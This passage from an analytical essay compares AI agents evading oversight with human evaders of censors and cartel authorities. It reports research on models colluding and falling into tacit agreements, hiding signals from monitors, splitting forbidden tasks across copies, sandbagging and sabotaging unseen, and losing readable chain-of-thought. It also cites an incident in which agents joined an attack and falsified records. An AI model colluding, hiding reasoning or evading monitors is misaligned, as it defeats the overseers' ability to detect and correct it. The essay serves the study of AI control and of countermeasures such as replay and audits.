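Copies of a model gave matching answers more often without trying than people did when they tried. The models also changed their answers when trying to match. For example, when asked for a positive number, they said "1" 6% of the time when answering freely and 79% of the time when trying to match. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made little difference on average.

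The similarity became a handicap when the copies had to give different answers. Copies of one model, Gemma 3 27B, still gave the same answer 93% of the time. Agents that wanted to divide up a forbidden job without communicating would therefore often choose the same part. A plan that needs several matches in a row is also likely to fail. If each match were independent, two copies with a 72% chance of matching on each question would match on five in a row only 19% of the time, though the figure for two people would be just 0.3%.

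An option that is obvious to people isn't always obvious to a model. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions that people in Amsterdam and Nottingham had answered in an earlier study. The models often matched each other at least as well as people did, but did worse where the obvious answer depended on culture. When choosing a time of the week, for example, people overwhelmingly picked Saturday night, while the models split between two options. More reasoning did not help. One model often reasoned at length and then chose the first option on the list, which failed because the researchers had shuffled the order. An overseer could likewise show each agent its options in a different order.

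The best evidence against silent coordination on a large scale comes from games with more than two players. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models only that the other players ran on the same model. Two frontier models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did better than game theory predicts for players who can't coordinate in nearly all the two-player games. Gemini reached the best possible joint result in five of the seven types of game. In games with four to six players and three options each, nine of the 11 smaller models did worse than the game-theory prediction in almost every case. The researchers did not test the frontier models in these larger games because it would have cost too much, so nobody knows whether the strongest models have the same weakness.

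Mixing models makes it harder for them to coordinate without messages. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) reports results from a game in which players earn the most if they all cooperate by taking the same risk. Without messages, models from four different families never cooperated, while models from one family did so 52% of the time. Once the models from one family could send messages, they always cooperated.

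Keeping copies of a model apart does less to prevent shared conventions than keeping people apart, so the human record gives too optimistic a picture here. But anyone who runs the agents can run another copy and ask it what it would choose. On average, that copy would match either agent as often as the agents match each other. A convention that comes only from training is therefore poorly hidden from an overseer who has the model. It becomes secret when the agents add something the overseer's copy has not seen, such as private notes.

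### Coded clues in front of an eavesdropper

To pass on information, agents also need a code that the monitor can't read. Lupu, Willi and Foerster (2025), in *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, tested this with a board game. Two partners share four secret words. Each turn, one partner gives three clues, which point to three of the words in a particular order. The other partner and an eavesdropper try to work out the order, and then everyone sees the answer, so the eavesdropper learns over time. The partners lose if the partner guessing is wrong twice or the eavesdropper is right twice, and win if they last eight turns.

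Human pairs won four of ten games (40%) against a language model that eavesdropped. When the researchers replayed the games with other models in place of the human decoder, the best of them, Claude 3.7, would have won about 17%. With Claude 3.7 or DeepSeek-R1 as the eavesdropper, the human pairs would have won only 20%. Pairs of copies of the same model did no better than pairs of different models.

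These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and ten games is a very small sample. Lupu and colleagues also wrote simple programs that chose and decoded clues using a table of word associations. Two programs with the same table understood each other even when the clues were obscure, while programs with different tables mostly failed. Shared training could in principle give copies of a model such a table, but the language models did not use it that way.

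At least one newer model seems to do better in a simpler game. In *For Your Eyes Only* (Shirnin and Kudelya, 2026), one copy of a model described two words, and another copy, with no shared memory, had to tell from the descriptions which word was the first copy's target. Each of the 300 word pairs was tried with each word as the target and counted as a success only if the second copy was right both times, so guessing would score 25%. When the seven models could signal openly, they scored between 69% and 100%. When they had to avoid signals that an inspector would flag, Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored 92%, while the other six scored between 5% and 64%. Some of the low scores came from models that used up their allowance of text before finishing.

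Pairs of different models scored between 40% and 83% on 30 word pairs that each model had handled perfectly when paired with a copy of itself. This is another reason to mix models.

The 92% result is worrying, but the test favoured the agents. The researchers had explained the game to both copies, so the receiver knew to look for a signal. The inspector was GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and was told to flag only obvious signals. A copy of Gemini 3.1 Pro might have caught far more, since it could have played the receiver's part itself. Until somebody runs that test, the result mainly shows that a weak monitor does poorly against two copies of a strong model. Human censors were at least roughly as clever as the people they read, so their record is too hopeful a guide for an overseer who uses weaker monitors to save money.

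### Reasons to coordinate

Human evaders wanted something the monitor was blocking, such as a protest, a cheap licence or a championship. AI agents get most of their aims from their training and tasks, and two agents with unrelated tasks may have nothing to offer each other. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes AI collusion as cooperation between agents with complementary incentives. If agents need such incentives, even those that are very good at covert coordination might not do it, because they lack a common aim against the overseer.

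In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) tested how readily agents collude. In competitive games, they offered an agent a private channel or secret strategic advice to share with a partner of its choice, and told it that this was unfair to the other players. Ten of the 12 models accepted at least 98% of offers. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused, but they accepted between 49% and 100% of offers when neutral wording replaced the warning.

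This may partly reflect a habit of accepting tools, since the same ten models accepted at least 95% of offers of fair tools that every player could use. Some of the motive also came from the instructions. When the researchers stopped telling agents to maximise their points, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the secret advice fell from 100% to 14%, though it still always accepted the private channel.

Many of the proposed alliances never formed because the partner refused. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 nearly always chose to share the advice with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refused, so only 3% and 5% of their offers, respectively, led to an alliance. This supports the view that agents may lack a common aim, at least when they run on different models. Copies of a willing model would probably not have this problem.

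A task can also give agents a motive to collude without anyone intending it. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that sellers running on DeepSeek-R1 tended towards tacit collusion even when they were instructed not to collude. Not every model behaves this way. Lee and Park measured nearly perfect collusion, a score of 0.98, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in markets with two sellers, but negative scores for five of the nine models.

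Copies may not even need a common aim to cooperate. Sinishaw and colleagues tested copies of GPT-5.6 Luna on the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by betraying the other, but both earn more if neither betrays than if both do. They told each copy to maximise its own reward, but the copies still achieved roughly half of the possible gain from cooperating. One explanation is that an agent has a reason to cooperate when it knows its partner reasons exactly as it does, because it can expect the partner to make the same choice.

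The human record probably overstates the risk from agents with separate tasks, because it mostly describes people who already wanted to evade somebody, but it may understate the risk from copies that face the same obstacle. Few wartime letter writers had a secret worth putting in code, and their reasons differed. Copies with the same task are likely to share any motive they have. In July, most of the agents on OpenAI's message board joined the attack on Hugging Face.

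### Replaying a suspect

An overseer can return an AI agent to an earlier point, change one word in a message it received and see whether it answers differently. A censor could question a letter writer but could not run this experiment on him. Idowu and colleagues suggest replaying episodes under changed conditions, removing part of the communication to see whether the coordination continues, and isolating some agents to question them. They also recommend random audits, so that agents can't predict when checks will come. Their proposals are conceptual, but Denamganaï's test, which exposed a code that a message monitor had missed, relied on replay.

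Replays need accurate records, and the agents in July had falsified some of theirs. The overseer also has to recreate the agents' surroundings, which is hard if they were using the public internet. A capable agent might recognise the replay as a test.

Idowu and colleagues consider the main difficulty in monitoring to be telling coordination from correlation, since agents with the same training may act alike without coordinating. The copies that agreed 58% of the time when answering freely are an example. Two people who gave the same unusual answer that often would look suspicious, but with copies, the overseer first has to find out how often they agree in isolation. This is easy to test because fresh copies are easy to make.

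### Reasoning that reveals less

Overseers have a further advantage in that they can read an agent's chain of thought as it reasons, which no censor could do with a suspect. This advantage may not last. Gizmodo notes that a 2025 paper with several OpenAI co-authors called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile".

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September, reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks without alerting OpenAI's internal monitors. According to the news site Forkast, the score for control over the chain of thought rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9%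 for Astra, and a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught less than 11% of cases when Astra had instructions to evade it.

OpenAI also gives reasons to be less worried. The results above come largely from tests in which somebody told the model to evade. The company has seen no sign that Astra hides reasoning in ordinary-looking text, which suggests that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

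Two of these points are weaker than they look. Passing on an agreed signal may need very little reasoning, so a limit on hidden reasoning would not rule it out. And a model whose reasoning reveals less could receive fewer flags even if it behaved no better. Astra was also less likely to break security restrictions in OpenAI's other evaluations, so its behavior probably did improve, but the number of flags alone does not show by how much.

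How long overseers can rely on the chain of thought depends on why it became less informative. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI attributes the decline to greater capability, not to Astra's new architecture, which repeats some of its internal computation before writing. If so, further progress will tend to make the problem worse, and the essay says this kind of monitoring probably won't survive another year unless somebody improves it. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worry more about the precedent, because other companies could take the architecture further, until people could not follow the models' reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry-wide standard.

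Even readable reasoning would not expose every kind of collusion. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* describes steering AI sellers towards either extreme collusion or strong competition. A second language model that read the sellers' reasoning could not distinguish the two cases.

For now, inspection works better on AI agents than the history of human censorship suggests. An overseer who relies mainly on reading agents' reasoning has an advantage over a censor, but that advantage is already shrinking. Replay should remain useful even if the chain of thought does not, because it compares what agents do under different conditions.

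### Fines, prison and informers

Competition authorities rely on fines, prison and the fear of informers as well as on detection. Idowu and colleagues look for equivalents for AI agents. A fine could become a lower reward in training, and prison could become the loss of tools or exclusion from the system. An overseer could recreate the fear of informers by rewarding the first agent to report a collusive arrangement.

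Banerjee proposed a rule for pricing programs in 2023. If a seller breaks a cartel by cutting its price and the others retaliate, the overseer compensates that seller. In theory the overseer never has to pay, because the promise of compensation makes every seller want to cut its price first.

Informers are harder to recruit among agents than this suggests. Agents could file false reports against rivals, or take turns colluding and reporting to collect the rewards. Agents that learned to collude by trial and error may have no internal representation of collusion, so they would have nothing to confess. A cartel is unstable because its members differ and one may lose its nerve and report the others, but copies of an agent in the same position may all report or all stay silent. In July none of the copies alerted a person, although nobody had offered them a reward for doing so.

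Punishment also requires a lasting identity. Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer could change 1% of a banned model's parameters and release it under a new name. This is a serious problem for a marketplace that admits other companies' agents, but much less so for a company that runs its own. However, the threat of later punishment may not deter that company's agents if they stop running when their tasks end.

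They also argue that blame is harder to assign among AI agents than in a human cartel, since nobody can easily say which part of a model's training produced the collusion. They are right about the cause, but identifying which agent did what can be easier. METR's investigators traced nearly all of a random sample of messages to the agents that wrote them, which few cartel investigators could do.

Distinguishing collusion from cooperation is a harder problem. Competing companies have little legitimate reason to discuss future prices, so an authority can treat such talk as suspicious. But agents on a shared project have to coordinate constantly, so a monitor can't treat coordination itself as a warning sign.

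The human record therefore overstates how well deterrence would work on AI agents, but it also understates what an overseer can do after catching one. A court cannot change the character of every potential offender, whereas a developer can retrain a model and so change all of its future copies. However, Mohsin and Rahman list training against an overseer among the settings in which collusion has appeared without anyone asking for it, so penalties during retraining may teach agents to hide.

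### Numbers and speed

Larger groups of agents can find it harder to collude. In Lee and Park's markets, adding a third seller lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's collusion score from 0.98 to 0.36 and GPT-5's from 0.56 to 0.27. Idowu and colleagues cite work by Keppo and colleagues in which adding agents reduced collusion, as did mixing algorithms. Experience with human cartels seems to apply fairly well to AI agents when coordination depends on every member keeping to a high price.

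Being numerous helps evaders more when they can divide a forbidden task into parts that look harmless. Mohsin and Rahman describe research in which an attack split across several copies of a model got past monitors that checked one copy at a time, unless the defender knew which copies belonged together. People can divide work this way too, but they have to recruit accomplices, whereas an agent with the right permission can start other agents itself.

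AI agents can communicate much faster than human evaders, which is the clearest reason to expect that stopping them will be harder than the human record suggests. Heinz Lüning, the spy in Havana, sent 48 letters before his arrest. On OpenAI's message board in July, 53 agents posted an average of 48 messages about every seven minutes over the first three hours. An AI monitor can read at that speed, but the people who must decide how to respond to an alarm cannot.
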